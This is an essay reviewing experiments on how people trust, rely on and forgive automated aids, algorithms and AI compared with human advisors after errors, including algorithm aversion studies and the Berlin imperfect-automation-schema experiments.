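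Rivalry could make people disuse the machine in particular. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) studied "John Henry effects", named after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. They proposed that operators become unwilling to use automation when they see themselves as competing with it, especially if they have invested a lot in doing the task unaided. A student who has just judged 200 slides and then sees her score next to a computer's might well feel this way. She would refuse its help without having lost any trust in it, and could do so even if it had never made a mistake. The schema, by contrast, predicts that she will turn against the machine only after seeing it err.

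It is unclear how these motives would affect people's choices when more than a few dollars' worth of coupons is at stake. *A Framework of Automation Use* gives reasons to expect both more and less disuse. People who care about the outcome put more effort into the task themselves and so could neglect a good aid, and some soldiers interviewed after the Gulf War said they had turned their automated systems off. Yet Dzindolet and colleagues also predict that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse in their own experiments. A student might give up 50 cents to be paid for her own work, but a soldier deciding whether someone is in the trees has much stronger reasons to use whichever source is more accurate.

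## Screening and route choice with expert and novice aids

The human aid in the soldier task was a previous participant, presumably another student with no training in spotting camouflage, while the machine was a purpose-built detector. Students may have expected fewer errors from the detector simply because they were comparing a specialist with an amateur. Researchers call a source's described level of expertise, such as "novice" or "expert", its "pedigree". If pedigree explains the difference, people should treat a machine and a person much alike when both are described as experts or both as novices.

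Lerch, Prietula and Kulik (1997) found that participants trusted an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, more than a human novice but not more than a human expert. Rieger and colleagues later found a similar order in a simulated medical X-ray task, where participants trusted a human expert most, then an AI, then a human novice. An experiment with only one human advisor could therefore show more trust in either the machine or the person, depending on the person's expertise.

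Labels can also favour the machine by accident, for example when only the machine is called an "expert". Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, describe a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues in which participants agreed more with the same argument about a logic problem when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a "human".

A second experiment by Dijkstra has the same weakness. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, reports that participants decided three law cases with help from an attorney's notes, which were always right, and an expert computer system, which was always wrong. They relied too much on the computer, and those who did so put in less mental effort than those who relied on the notes, which is the opposite of watching the machine more closely. However, some may have chosen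 the computer because they wanted to save effort. Dijkstra did not vary the computer's expertise, so, as Spain points out, it is hard to know how much the word "expert" contributed.

### The screening experiment

Madhavan and Wiegmann separated the two factors in an experiment published in 2007, the same year as their review. Participants screened luggage for contraband in 200 trials, with advice on each bag. The experimenters varied whether the advisor was a human or a machine, whether they described it as a novice or an expert, and whether it was right 70% or 90% of the time, and they tested all eight combinations.

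The screening and route-choice experiments measured participants' trust, how reliable they thought the advisor was, and how often they accepted its advice. Researchers often divide acceptance into "compliance", which means acting on a warning, and "reliance", which in this narrower sense means accepting an all-clear. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance. Neither compliance nor reliance measures how closely people monitor the advisor.

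Participants trusted experts more than novices overall. When the machine was right 70% of the time, they at first complied more with the "expert" than with the "novice". The difference faded as they learned how accurate the machine was, and by the end they complied more with the novice. They thought the expert machine was more reliable than the equally accurate novice machine at 90% accuracy, but less reliable at 70%. Spain concludes that participants forgave novices' errors more readily than experts'.

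Madhavan's luggage-screening experiment from the first section had the same design. Errors reduced participants' reliance on expert machines more than on expert humans, but when the aid was a novice, participants relied more on the machine than on the person. Pedigree therefore matters a great deal, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same label had different effects on a machine and a person.

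### Why an expert machine could end up below a novice

Learning from experience should normally bring two estimates closer together without reversing their order. Suppose an operator expects a novice machine to be right on 75% of bags and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen it judge 20 bags. She expects 93% from an expert person and holds that belief equally firmly. If each source then gets 140 of 200 bags right, her estimates become

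(15 + 140) / 220 ≈ 70% for the novice machine, and

(18.6 + 140) / 220 ≈ 72% for the expert person.

The expert is still slightly ahead. Suppose the operator also expects 93% from an expert machine, but holds the all-or-none belief from the previous section that a machine is either sound (99% accurate) or broken (60% accurate). Sixty errors in 200 bags would make her almost certain that it is broken, but only 20 would make her almost certain that it is sound, because a broken machine would have made about 80.

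| Advisor | Expected accuracy at first | After 180 of 200 correct | After 140 of 200 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert" machine | 93% | 99% | 60% |
| "Expert" person | 93% | 90% | 72% |
| "Novice" machine | 75% | 89% | 70% |

These invented numbers reproduce the main pattern in the experiment. The expert machine ranks first when advisors are right 90% of the time and last when they are right 70% of the time. The operator is wrong in both cases because she assumed from the start that an expert machine could not be mediocre, and experience cannot correct her.

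The example implies that an operator would turn against the expert machine after one or two errors, but participants' preference for it faded more gradually. The example also doesn't explain why Madhavan's participants still gave machines the higher trust ratings. Perhaps participants rated machines in general but accepted advice based on how well this particular machine was performing. Or they may have been disappointed in the expert and judged it against their expectations instead of estimating its accuracy.

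### How long a description lasts

If a description only sets the operator's first expectations, its effect should disappear once she has seen the aid at work. In a warehouse simulation by Mayer (2008), which Spain cites, participants who had read that the automation would perform well depended on it more than those who had read that it would perform poorly, but only in the first session.

In a luggage-screening experiment by Merritt and Ilgen (2008), also cited by Spain, participants read that a detection system was either accurate and dependable or inaccurate and prone to breakdowns. Their perceptions of the system affected their trust more than its actual characteristics did. First impressions may last longer when it is hard to tell whether the aid was right.

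Spain's own experiment supports this. He had 115 participants look for hidden military targets in simulated radar images with an automated aid that he described as an expert or a novice. The aid displayed its confidence for each image. The label and the displayed confidence both affected trust, compliance and accuracy, particularly when the images were poor. Participants who can see little have to depend more on what they have heard about the aid. Those with the expert aid also reported more targets that weren't there, so the label made them more willing to act on a warning.

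### Conflicting advice about a convoy route

In the screening experiment, each participant had one advisor. Operators often have several and may have to choose between them. In 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were heading for each other when automated systems on board told one pilot to climb and the other to descend. The first pilot instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the planes collided.

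Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, studied such conflicts with a computer task called Convoy Leader. Forty participants chose a route for a military convoy, using explicit guidance from a human aid and information from an automated map. The three scenarios had a low, moderate or high risk of attack. Participants followed the human less when the risk was higher, which suggests that they relied more on the map. But they reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on each source.

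Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, doubted this result, partly because the sample was small and the human's recommendations may have been inconsistent across scenarios. They asked 126 students to make a single choice among three routes. A map showed where bombs had exploded and which areas the enemy held, and one route avoided these dangers best. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route. Neither the map nor the officer supported the third.

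Slightly more students followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not significant. Students who thought the situation riskier trusted the officer more, by a fifth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of perceived risk (β = .20, p = .009). Perceived risk was unrelated to trust in the map. Students who found the task more demanding trusted the map less (β = −.23, p = .007).

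The contrast with the earlier experiment is weaker than it looks. Lyons and Stokes varied the danger and measured reliance, while Pearson and colleagues asked students how risky the situation felt and measured trust. The students answered after choosing a route, so their choice may have influenced their answers. The questionnaires about the officer and the map also had different items, so it is hard to tell whether students trusted the officer or the map more.

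The comparison also favored the officer, because he stated his recommendation aloud, while students had to work out the best route from the map themselves. This could explain why students with a higher workload trusted the map less, and their lower trust may have little to do with machines as such. A second paper on the experiment, *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016), reports that students who perceived more risk also rated the officer higher on ability, benevolence and integrity. Half a minute of video gave them little evidence of his integrity, so they may have rated him higher because they were frightened and wanted someone to trust.

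*Leading the Convoy* compares the 126 students with 29 members of special operations forces, whose average age was 38. The soldiers were significantly more likely than the students to take the route that neither source recommended (p = .011). They also thought the situation was less risky and the task less demanding. People with relevant experience may be confident enough to disregard both kinds of advice, so the students' choices are a poor guide to how professionals would decide between a machine and a colleague.

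### When the machine has the better pedigree

Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019), in *Who's the real expert here?*, varied expertise, which none of these convoy experiments did. They used a similar task and modelled their descriptions on those of Madhavan and Wiegmann. Participants received advice from a human and a machine together. They generally trusted the human more, and trusted the machine more only when it had a far greater pedigree. Trust strongly predicted whose advice they followed.

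If people responded only to the stated expertise, their preference for the human should have disappeared when both advisors were described as equally expert. But people may expect different accuracy from a human and a program with the same label. A participant might trust an expert officer more because she thinks he understands insurgents better than any expert program could, not because he is human. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Out with the humans, in with the machines*, found that people making forecasts rated human advisors as more expert and more useful than machine advisors, so how expert a source seems depends on more than its description.

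The task could explain why the human had the advantage here, while Madhavan's participants gave higher trust ratings to machines. People may find it natural for a machine to scan X-ray images and for a person to judge where an ambush is likely. The presence of both advisors could also matter, because a participant whose advisors conflict has to reject the advice of one and may find it harder to reject the person's, whereas a participant with a single advisor judges whether it is good enough.

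An experimenter could test the first explanation by asking participants how often they expect each advisor to be right, then comparing their trust in humans and machines they expect to be equally accurate. If they still preferred the human, presumed expertise would not be enough to explain the preference.

The convoy experiments measured trust and route choices but did not record how long participants studied the map or whether they checked the officer's claims. The 2016 experiment also could not measure forgiveness, because each student made only one decision.

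### Why errors on easy items cost the most

Trust in an aid also depends on which errors it makes. In Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), participants looked for targets with an automated aid that erred on easy or difficult trials. Spain reports that errors on tasks people found easy damaged trust more than errors on difficult ones.

One reason is that operators are more likely to notice errors on easy tasks. Suppose an airport screener examines every image herself and can find 95% of the knives in clear images but only 40% of those in cluttered ones. If a program misses 20 knives in clear images, she notices 19 of the errors. If it misses 20 in cluttered images, she notices only eight. The program seems more than twice as bad in the first case, even if she gives every error she notices the same weight.

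She may also draw a stronger conclusion from an error on an easy image. People who miss obvious knives usually miss hidden ones too, and she may assume the same is true of the program. But a program can fail on images that people find easy and do well on ones they find hard. If she ignores its advice on cluttered images because it missed an obvious knife, she loses its help where she most needs it.

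In this example, the program that loses more of her trust is also the less dangerous one, as long as she keeps looking at the images herself. When the program misses 20 knives in clear images, she misses only one of them, compared with 12 when the 20 are in cluttered images. In the benchmark from the first section, d (the chance that a check catches an error) is 0.95 for clear images and 0.4 for cluttered ones, so checking is worth more for clear images if the program errs equally often on both. If she lets the program clear bags unchecked, all 20 knives get through in either case.

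A loss of trust might also explain a result of Maltz and Shinar (2003), who found that an imperfect aid for detecting targets improved performance on difficult images but impaired it on easy ones. They thought that the aid added to participants' workload on the easy images. Spain suggests instead that participants noticed the aid's mistakes on those images, lost trust in it and relied on themselves too much. Maltz and Shinar did not measure trust, so we can't tell from their experiment which explanation is better.

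### A test with generative AI

Generative AI often fails at things people find easy and succeeds at things they find hard, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether errors on easy tasks put people off using such tools. Their 577 participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

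Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. Since a higher bid did not raise the price, they had no reason to bid less than the chance was worth to them. Someone who cares only about average winnings and expects success 60% of the time should bid 0.6 × $0.50 = $0.30.

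As expected, bids fell with more errors, averaging $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. By the same calculation, these bids correspond to expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, while the tool's success rates in the demonstration were 90%, 70% and 50%. Bids fell much less than performance did. But participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's. Some may also have bid low to avoid losing money.

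The results did not support the prediction about easy errors. Participants bid $0.23 on average after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not significant (p = .161). The difficulty of the failed tasks also did not matter more when there were several errors.

Anthis and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire before and after the task, and found that errors on easy tasks significantly affected what participants expected AI to do for them (p = .036). They also cite two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate when it failed on easy tasks. So these errors may lower people's opinion of a tool without making them much less willing to use it.

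The design may also have removed one of the two reasons easy errors matter. Participants saw whether each diagram was right and then got a summary of the results, so they could notice a hard error as readily as an easy one. The screener in the example above gets no such feedback. If easy errors damage trust mainly because people notice more of them, the damage should largely disappear when people learn about every error, as it did here.

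Familiarity with AI might also matter. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, but the other participants did not. People who follow the subject may already expect AI to fail at simple things, much as students in the soldier task trusted the detector more once they knew why it might err.

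The experiment had no human advisor, so it doesn't show whether people would forgive a person for the same easy errors. All 577 participants saw at least one error before they bid, so the experiment also doesn't show how much trust the first error removes. The perfect automation schema implies that most of the loss comes from that error.

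## Forecasts from a statistical model or a person after both have erred

An experimenter can compare how people react to a machine's errors and a person's by showing the errors to some participants and hiding them from others. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) did this with forecasts in *Algorithm Aversion*, where the term means choosing a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) point out in *Watch Me Improve* that other researchers use it for a general reluctance to rely on algorithms, even ones people have never seen at work. That general reluctance is not evidence about forgiveness, because forgiveness is a reaction to errors.

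The forecasting experiments measured bets, confidence and use of advice, but not monitoring. Participants had little reason to monitor, because they learned the right answer after each practice forecast without having to look for it.

### Betting on a model or on oneself

In three of the five studies, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read application data about past students, such as test scores and interview quality, and estimated each student's percentile for success among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. In the other two studies, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers.

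Participants first went through 10 or 15 practice forecasts, except for a control group that skipped this stage. Some saw how the model performed, some saw how the human performed, and some saw both. (In Study 2, everyone saw both.) All participants then chose whether their earnings would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's. In the first admissions study, for example, they chose one forecaster for ten new forecasts and earned $1 for each forecast that came within five percentiles of the truth.

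The model's forecasts were more accurate than the human forecasts in every study. The human forecasts had 15–29% more error in the admissions task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Of those who had seen both forecasters, 83% had seen the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even the participants who had seen the model do better bet on it significantly less often than those who had never seen it perform.

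In Studies 1, 2, 3a and 3b, however, the human forecaster was the participant herself, so her bet reflected how good she thought she was, much like the choice of whose answers would earn the coupons in the soldier task. In Study 2, for example, when Dietvorst and colleagues paid participants for coming within 20 percentiles instead of five, participants became more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and bet on the model less. Collins, in a text also titled *Algorithm aversion*, reports that Logg and colleagues found a weaker preference for algorithms when the alternative was people's own estimate instead of another person's. People may forgive their own mistakes without being more forgiving of a colleague's.

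### Betting on a stranger

Only Study 4 is relevant to whether people forgive an advisor. Each of its 354 participants saw exactly what one participant in Study 1 had seen, then bet on either the model's forecasts or that person's. Again, seeing the model perform made people less likely to bet on it, though the effect was smaller. The published test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.23 between having seen both forecasters and betting against the model, compared with 0.38 when the alternative was people's own forecasts.

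Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The averages for Study 4 were:

| Confidence in | Saw neither forecaster | Saw only this forecaster | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 3.30 | 2.86 | 2.87 |
| The other person | 3.11 | 2.79 | 2.97 |

Confidence in the stranger fell too. Among people who saw only one forecaster, it fell by 0.44 points for the model and 0.32 for the stranger, not a large difference. Among those who saw both, it fell by 0.43 for the model and only 0.14 for the stranger, even though the stranger usually did worse. So most of the leniency toward the stranger in these ratings appeared when people could compare the two forecasters.

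People who had seen the model forecast had good reason to lose confidence in it, and they still overestimated its accuracy. Participants estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentiles. Those who had seen neither said 53% for the model and 45% for the person, but the average bonuses imply that the true figures were about 18% and 14%. Those who had seen only the model gave it a lower estimate of 38%, about twice the true rate.

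People who saw both forecasters estimated 43% for the model and 40% for the person. Both estimates were far too high, but the gap between them was nearly right, since the actual difference was about four points. Anyone who believed these numbers should have bet on the model. Across the five studies, though, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. Seeing the model err could therefore lead people to choose the human by removing most of the lead they expected the model to have, even if they didn't come to think the model was worse.

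### The same bad advice with two labels

In Study 4 the model and the stranger made different mistakes, but Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, gave participants the same advice and told some it came from a person and others it came from a computer. According to Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021) in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, participants made 14 forecasts about managing medical operations, such as how long surgery would take. The advice was close to the right answer until the sixth forecast, when it was far off.

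Prahl and Van Swol found that after the bad advice, people reduced their use of the computer's advice more than their use of the person's. They did not find that people generally used human advice more. Since the advice was identical, labeling it as human or computer must have caused the difference. This is some of the cleanest evidence that people forgive a human advisor more readily, when forgiveness is measured by reliance.

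People can forgive a computer's errors less readily than a person's and still rely more on the computer. Suppose they move 60% of the way toward a computer's advice before an error and 48% afterwards, and 45% before and 40% after for a person's advice. The computer loses 12 percentage points and the person loses five, but people still follow the computer more.

The size of the fall in this experiment may also not carry over to ordinary work. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, notes that the experiment used "winner takes all" rewards, which encourage extreme forecasts. A participant who must beat everyone else has a reason to depart from advice that others may be following. This would affect responses to both labels, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them. But a planner who only needs to be roughly right each week might react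 less strongly.

Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern in an online forecasting experiment with 452 participants. People relied equally on human and algorithmic advisors whose performance they had not seen, but differently once they had seen the advisors err.

A 1999 study by Dijkstra seems to point the other way. Logg and colleagues cite it as finding that people still preferred an algorithm after seeing it err. But Berger and colleagues cite it as showing that people keep relying on bad advice when they cannot tell that it is bad. If Berger and colleagues are right, the study offers little evidence about forgiveness, because people can't forgive an error they haven't noticed.

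### Blaming the person and replacing the machine

Renier and colleagues asked about a wider range of reactions than the betting studies, which recorded a choice and a few ratings. Their participants read a story in which either a human or an algorithm wrongly rejected John's application for a job or a mortgage. The participants took no advice themselves and lost nothing from the mistake. Of the 880 people recruited, 709 passed the checks that they had read the story properly.

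On scales from 1 to 5, participants rated the error less acceptable when an algorithm made it (2.59) than when a human did (2.81), and they forgave the algorithm less (2.47 compared with 2.75). Both forgiveness scores are below the midpoint of 3, so people were reluctant to forgive either. The pattern was similar for mild and severe consequences, and for jobs and mortgages.

But they blamed the human more (3.81 compared with 3.38) and held him more accountable, and these differences were larger than the one in forgiveness. Renier and colleagues had predicted this combination, reasoning that blame and forgiveness both apply less to machines. From the forgiveness score alone, we can't tell whether someone who disagrees that "the decision maker should be forgiven" is angry with the algorithm or simply thinks that a program is not the kind of thing one forgives.

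What participants wanted to do is easier to interpret. They were more inclined to stop using the algorithm (3.38) than to fire the human (2.44), but the two actions aren't equivalent. An employee who is fired loses their income, so a participant might oppose the firing even while thinking that the employee should never assess another application. A fairer comparison would be between switching off the algorithm and moving the employee to other work. Participants also agreed more strongly that the algorithm should be improved than that the human should be trained (4.64 compared with 4.17), which suggests that many thought the algorithm could be fixed.

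Research on consumers reaches the opposite conclusion about forgiveness. Srinivasan (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, studied how people respond to a brand after a harmful error, expecting a less negative response when an algorithm made the error. The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) summarises the results as showing that people forgive algorithms used in marketing more than they forgive humans.

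The two sets of results may be compatible, because consumers were judging the company behind the algorithm. If people think a program is less responsible than a person for what it does, they may also see less wrongdoing by a company when its program fails than when its employee does. An operator deciding whether to take the next piece of advice is more concerned with whether the source will be wrong again. In the story about John, participants were about equally willing to keep using the company whether a human or an algorithm had made the mistake.

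### Do people think that only humans learn?

A common explanation for the harsher treatment of machines is that people expect humans to learn from mistakes and algorithms to repeat them. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants held this view. On a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better), those in Study 4 gave average ratings of 3.81 for learning from mistakes and 3.77 for getting better with practice.

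These ratings were exploratory and don't show that the belief caused the bets. Participants gave the human an even bigger advantage, 4.04, for finding underappreciated candidates. Someone could bet on the human for that reason without expecting him to learn anything.

The belief was also a poor reason to bet on the stranger in Study 4. He received feedback during practice but none during the ten forecasts that counted, so he had nothing further to learn from. There is also no sign that practice had helped. The human forecasts were off by an average of 26.7 percentiles in the practice round and 26.6 in the paid round. (The practice figure covers only people who saw both forecasters.) To match the model's practice error of 23.1, the stranger would have had to cut his error by 13%, whereas participants in the airline task would have had to cut theirs by almost half.

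Berger and colleagues tested the explanation by showing some participants an advisor that improved over time and others one that did not. Seeing an algorithm err made people rely on it less, but this effect disappeared when people saw the algorithm improve. This is better evidence than the ratings because the experiment varied the supposed cause.

It leaves another possibility open. An advisor that improves makes its best forecasts last, just before the participant decides how much to rely on it. Suppose one algorithm's errors are 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, and another's are 20 every time. Both average 20, but a person who expects the next error to resemble the last will prefer the improving one, whether or not she thinks it can learn. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling participants that the improving algorithm will receive no further updates. If they still relied on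 it just as much, its latest accuracy would matter more to them than its capacity to learn.

High expectations are the other familiar explanation. The control group in Study 3b expected the airline model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but participants got about two. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a representative German survey in which people underestimated how often credit-scoring algorithms err and were willing to accept even fewer errors than they estimated.

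But people who had seen the model's forecasts put its number at 15, and people who had seen their own put theirs at eight. Both estimates were about half of the control group's, so experience lowered them by a similar proportion. The model's estimate could fall further in absolute terms because it started higher, even if people were no harsher toward machines. In Study 3a, people who had watched the model also rated its performance as about what they had expected, so they don't seem to have been shocked by it.

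People may also dislike the *kind* of errors that models make. Feddersen reports an experiment by Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) in which people became less sensitive to each extra unit of error as errors grew. They preferred variable human judgements to steadier algorithmic ones, even when the algorithm was more accurate. For example, suppose displeasure equals the square root of the error. A model that is always off by 20 causes a displeasure of about 4.5 each time. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 50 the other half has a larger average error, 25, but causes an average displeasure of about 3.5.

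Someone with this preference would choose the person for the chance of a perfect prediction. That doesn't fit Study 3b well, because participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make one. Even among those who thought so, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it (55%) than people who had not (63%).

### When a machine deserves harsher treatment

The belief that algorithms repeat their mistakes is sometimes correct. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* lists, among the proposed reasons for people's mistrust, that they expect systematic errors to continue. If a program that cannot update itself misreads a foreign degree as no degree, it will do so for every applicant with the same record until somebody corrects it. A tired admissions officer who overlooks the degree once will probably notice it next time.

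Suppose 10% of applicants have foreign degrees. The program is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else, while the officer is wrong about 20% of applicants of either kind. The possible policies give these error rates:

- using only the officer: 20%
- using only the program: 10%
- using the officer for foreign degrees and the program for the rest: 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

Being harsher with the program makes sense only where its fault applies. An operator who abandons it makes ten times as many errors as one who sends only the applicants with foreign degrees to the officer. Even if she can't tell which applicants are affected, she should keep the program, since it is wrong half as often as the officer. Participants in the forecasting studies could not use a mixed policy, because they had to choose one forecaster for all their paid forecasts.

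A missed forecast is also weaker evidence of a fault than a misread degree. Two students with identical applications can have quite different careers, and even the best possible model would then be wrong about at least one of them. The admissions model's forecasts had a correlation of only .53 with the real outcomes, though this was still higher than the .16 for human forecasts. Much of the error participants saw in the model probably came from uncertainty that no forecaster could have removed.

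People make persistent errors too. An admissions officer who undervalues applicants from small colleges may do so for his whole career, and his mistakes may be harder to trace than a program's. It is better to compare how often each source will be wrong in future cases. By that standard, most participants who saw the model outperform the human and then bet on the human made a mistake.

Firms may also pass over algorithms that would reduce their errors. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use forecasting algorithms, and those that did made fewer errors. The survey doesn't show that algorithms caused the difference, as firms that adopt them may be better run in other ways. Berger and colleagues mention letting people make small adjustments to an algorithm's output as one remedy. That could help when people know something the model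 doesn't, like the officer who can recognise a foreign degree.

### Aircraft, cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared an AI algorithm with a human analyst as sources of advice. Their participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from an earlier survey in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a verdict from the algorithm or the analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether the verdict was right.

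Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for one source than for the other. The cadets did, however, change their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the advisor had undergone extensive testing and training as when they read that this was still in progress. The experiment did not measure how an advisor's error affected reliance on its later advice, so it can't show which source people forgive more readily.

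Kahn and colleagues also found that the public accepted wrong advice in 9.0% of the easier trials with AI advice and rejected correct advice in 45.1%. For the cadets, the figures were 3.9% and 44.4%. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public but no less averse to algorithms.

The figure of about 45% appears to be a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, only about half of which had correct advice. Taken literally, it would mean that both groups rejected around 90% of the correct advice they received. That is hard to believe of the cadets, who had classified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice and so would usually have already agreed with correct advice. The count probably includes many trials in which they kept a right answer that matched the advice.

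A rough correction assumes that first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, which was 77% of the time for cadets and 52% for the public. Cadets would then have had a wrong first answer and correct AI advice on about 59 trials, and would have switched on about 29 of them, or half. The public would have switched on about 78 of 382 such trials, or a fifth. The practice rounds had no time limit, so these estimates could be well off, but the cadets may have been considerably more willing to accept correct advice than the matching 45% figures suggest.

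Even the corrected figures would not show that people are averse to machines in particular, because Kahn and colleagues give this breakdown only for the algorithm's advice. People who had just committed to an answer may have been equally reluctant to change it for the human analyst.

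## Three Berlin experiments in which people trusted the human more

Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), three psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin, tested how a mistake affects trust in an advisor, which Kahn and colleagues did not measure. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, they varied the source of the advice and whether that source made an obvious mistake. They wanted to extend the perfect automation schema to modern AI, reasoning that people would see AI as more expert than older software, expect more of it, and lose more trust when it erred. Instead, participants trusted a human colleague more than either AI or older software, whether or not they had seen a mistake.

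### One wrong recommendation in ten

Each experiment took about ten minutes online and had 300 participants who had passed an attention check. Each participant made ten decisions with advice from a single source. They read that the source was either an innovative AI based on deep neural networks, a well-established decision support system with a fixed algorithm, or an experienced colleague who knew which details to pay attention to. All participants read that their source was more than 90% reliable.

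Participants saw each case for at least five seconds, pressed a key to see the recommendation, and then entered their own decision. For half of them, all ten recommendations were right. For the other half, the seventh was obviously wrong.

In the first experiment, participants decided on loans for fictional applicants, and the bad recommendation was to grant a full loan to someone with no job and a lot of debt. The results contradicted the schema. Most earlier studies had used visual detection tasks, so Rieger and colleagues switched to simulated X-rays, in which participants estimated what percentage of the tissue was bright enough to be possibly malignant. This time the bad recommendation was 8%, which counted as harmless, when the true figure was 59%.

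The X-rays still came with a name, age, job and family status, which might have made a human advisor seem more suitable. The third experiment therefore removed all personal details. Participants estimated the share of reactive particles, shown as orange pixels, in containers at a chemical plant. The percentages were the same as for the X-rays.

After the tenth decision, participants rated their trust in the source from 0 to 100. These averages combine people who had seen a mistake with people who had not:

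| Task | Participants analysed | Human expert | AI | Conventional decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 281 | 84.73 | 76.35 | 78.31 |
| X-rays | 268 | 82.60 | 65.74 | 69.57 |
| Chemical plant | 274 | 78.75 | 66.75 | 67.13 |

People trusted the human significantly more than either machine in all three experiments. It made little difference whether the machine was an AI or the older kind of software.

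### The level of trust and the drop in trust

The mistake lowered trust in the X-ray and plant experiments. In the loan experiment, trust was 81.48 without a mistake and 77.71 with one, a difference just short of significance (p = .053). But participants who had seen the mistake departed further from the recommendations and thought the source less reliable. The mistake did not reduce trust in the machines more than it reduced trust in the human, which is the important result for forgiveness.

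Rieger and colleagues called this pattern an "imperfect automation schema". *Imperfect Automation Schema*, a short glossary entry by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, defines it as a pattern in which trust in AI is always lower than trust in human experts, but both fall after a failure and slowly recover in the same way.

Experimenters can easily mistake a higher level of trust for a smaller drop. Suppose an operator's trust in a colleague falls from 86 to 82 after an error, and her trust in a program falls from 78 to 74 after the same error. She has forgiven them equally, but an experimenter who asked her only afterwards would see just the 82 and the 74, and might conclude that she had forgiven the colleague more.

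Her behaviour could be misleading even if the experimenter observed it both before and after the errors. Suppose she accepts advice unchecked from any source she trusts at 75 or above. After the errors, she starts checking the program but still accepts the colleague's advice unchecked. She seems to have forgiven only the colleague, although each error lowered her trust by the same four points. If her trust in the program had started at 70, she would have checked it from the first case, before it had made any mistake.

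The Berlin experiments measured reliance, based on how far participants' answers departed from the recommendations. They did not measure checking, so we don't know whether people have such a threshold.

### How large a difference could have gone unnoticed

The experiments were better suited to comparing levels of trust than drops in trust after a mistake. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that a difference in drops would have been significant only if trust in the machines had fallen further than trust in the human by about 8 points for loans, 10 for X-rays and 11 for the plant. The average drop in the loan experiment was less than 4 points. If trust had fallen by 2 points for the human and 7 for the machines, none of the three experiments would have been likely to detect the difference. The human's lead in level of trust, which was between 6 and 17 points, was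 easier to detect.

Participants also rated their trust only at the end, after three more correct recommendations. By then, a steep drop might have largely disappeared. Take the student in the soldier example, who believes that a machine is either sound or broken. Her estimates of accuracy in this experiment would be:

| | After six correct | After the error | After three more correct | After ten correct, no error |
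|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 99% | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| Person | 82% | 79% | 81% | 85% |

The error lowers trust in the machine by about ten points and trust in the person by three. But at the end, when the researchers ask, both ratings are only about three points below where they would have been without an error. The researchers would therefore find equal forgiveness in someone who had briefly been much harsher on the machine.

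This student would still rate the machine well above the person, but the Berlin participants rated the human higher. So the experiments cast doubt on the idea that people trust machines more at first, but much less doubt on the idea that one error reduces trust in a machine more than trust in a person.

The measure of reliance has a similar problem. In the loan experiment, participants' decisions differed from the recommendations by an average of 3,905 if they had seen the mistake and 2,601 if they had not. If these averages include the seventh trial, part of the difference comes from participants rejecting the bad recommendation, which doesn't show how they treated the source afterwards. The last three trials alone would be a better measure of forgiveness.

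### The participants who followed the mistake

Rieger and colleagues left out everyone who gave exactly the wrong answer that the source had recommended. This removed 19 people from the loan experiment, 32 from the X-ray experiment and 26 from the plant experiment, or about one in six of those who received a bad recommendation. The researchers said they couldn't tell whether these people had trusted the source too much or hadn't been paying attention.

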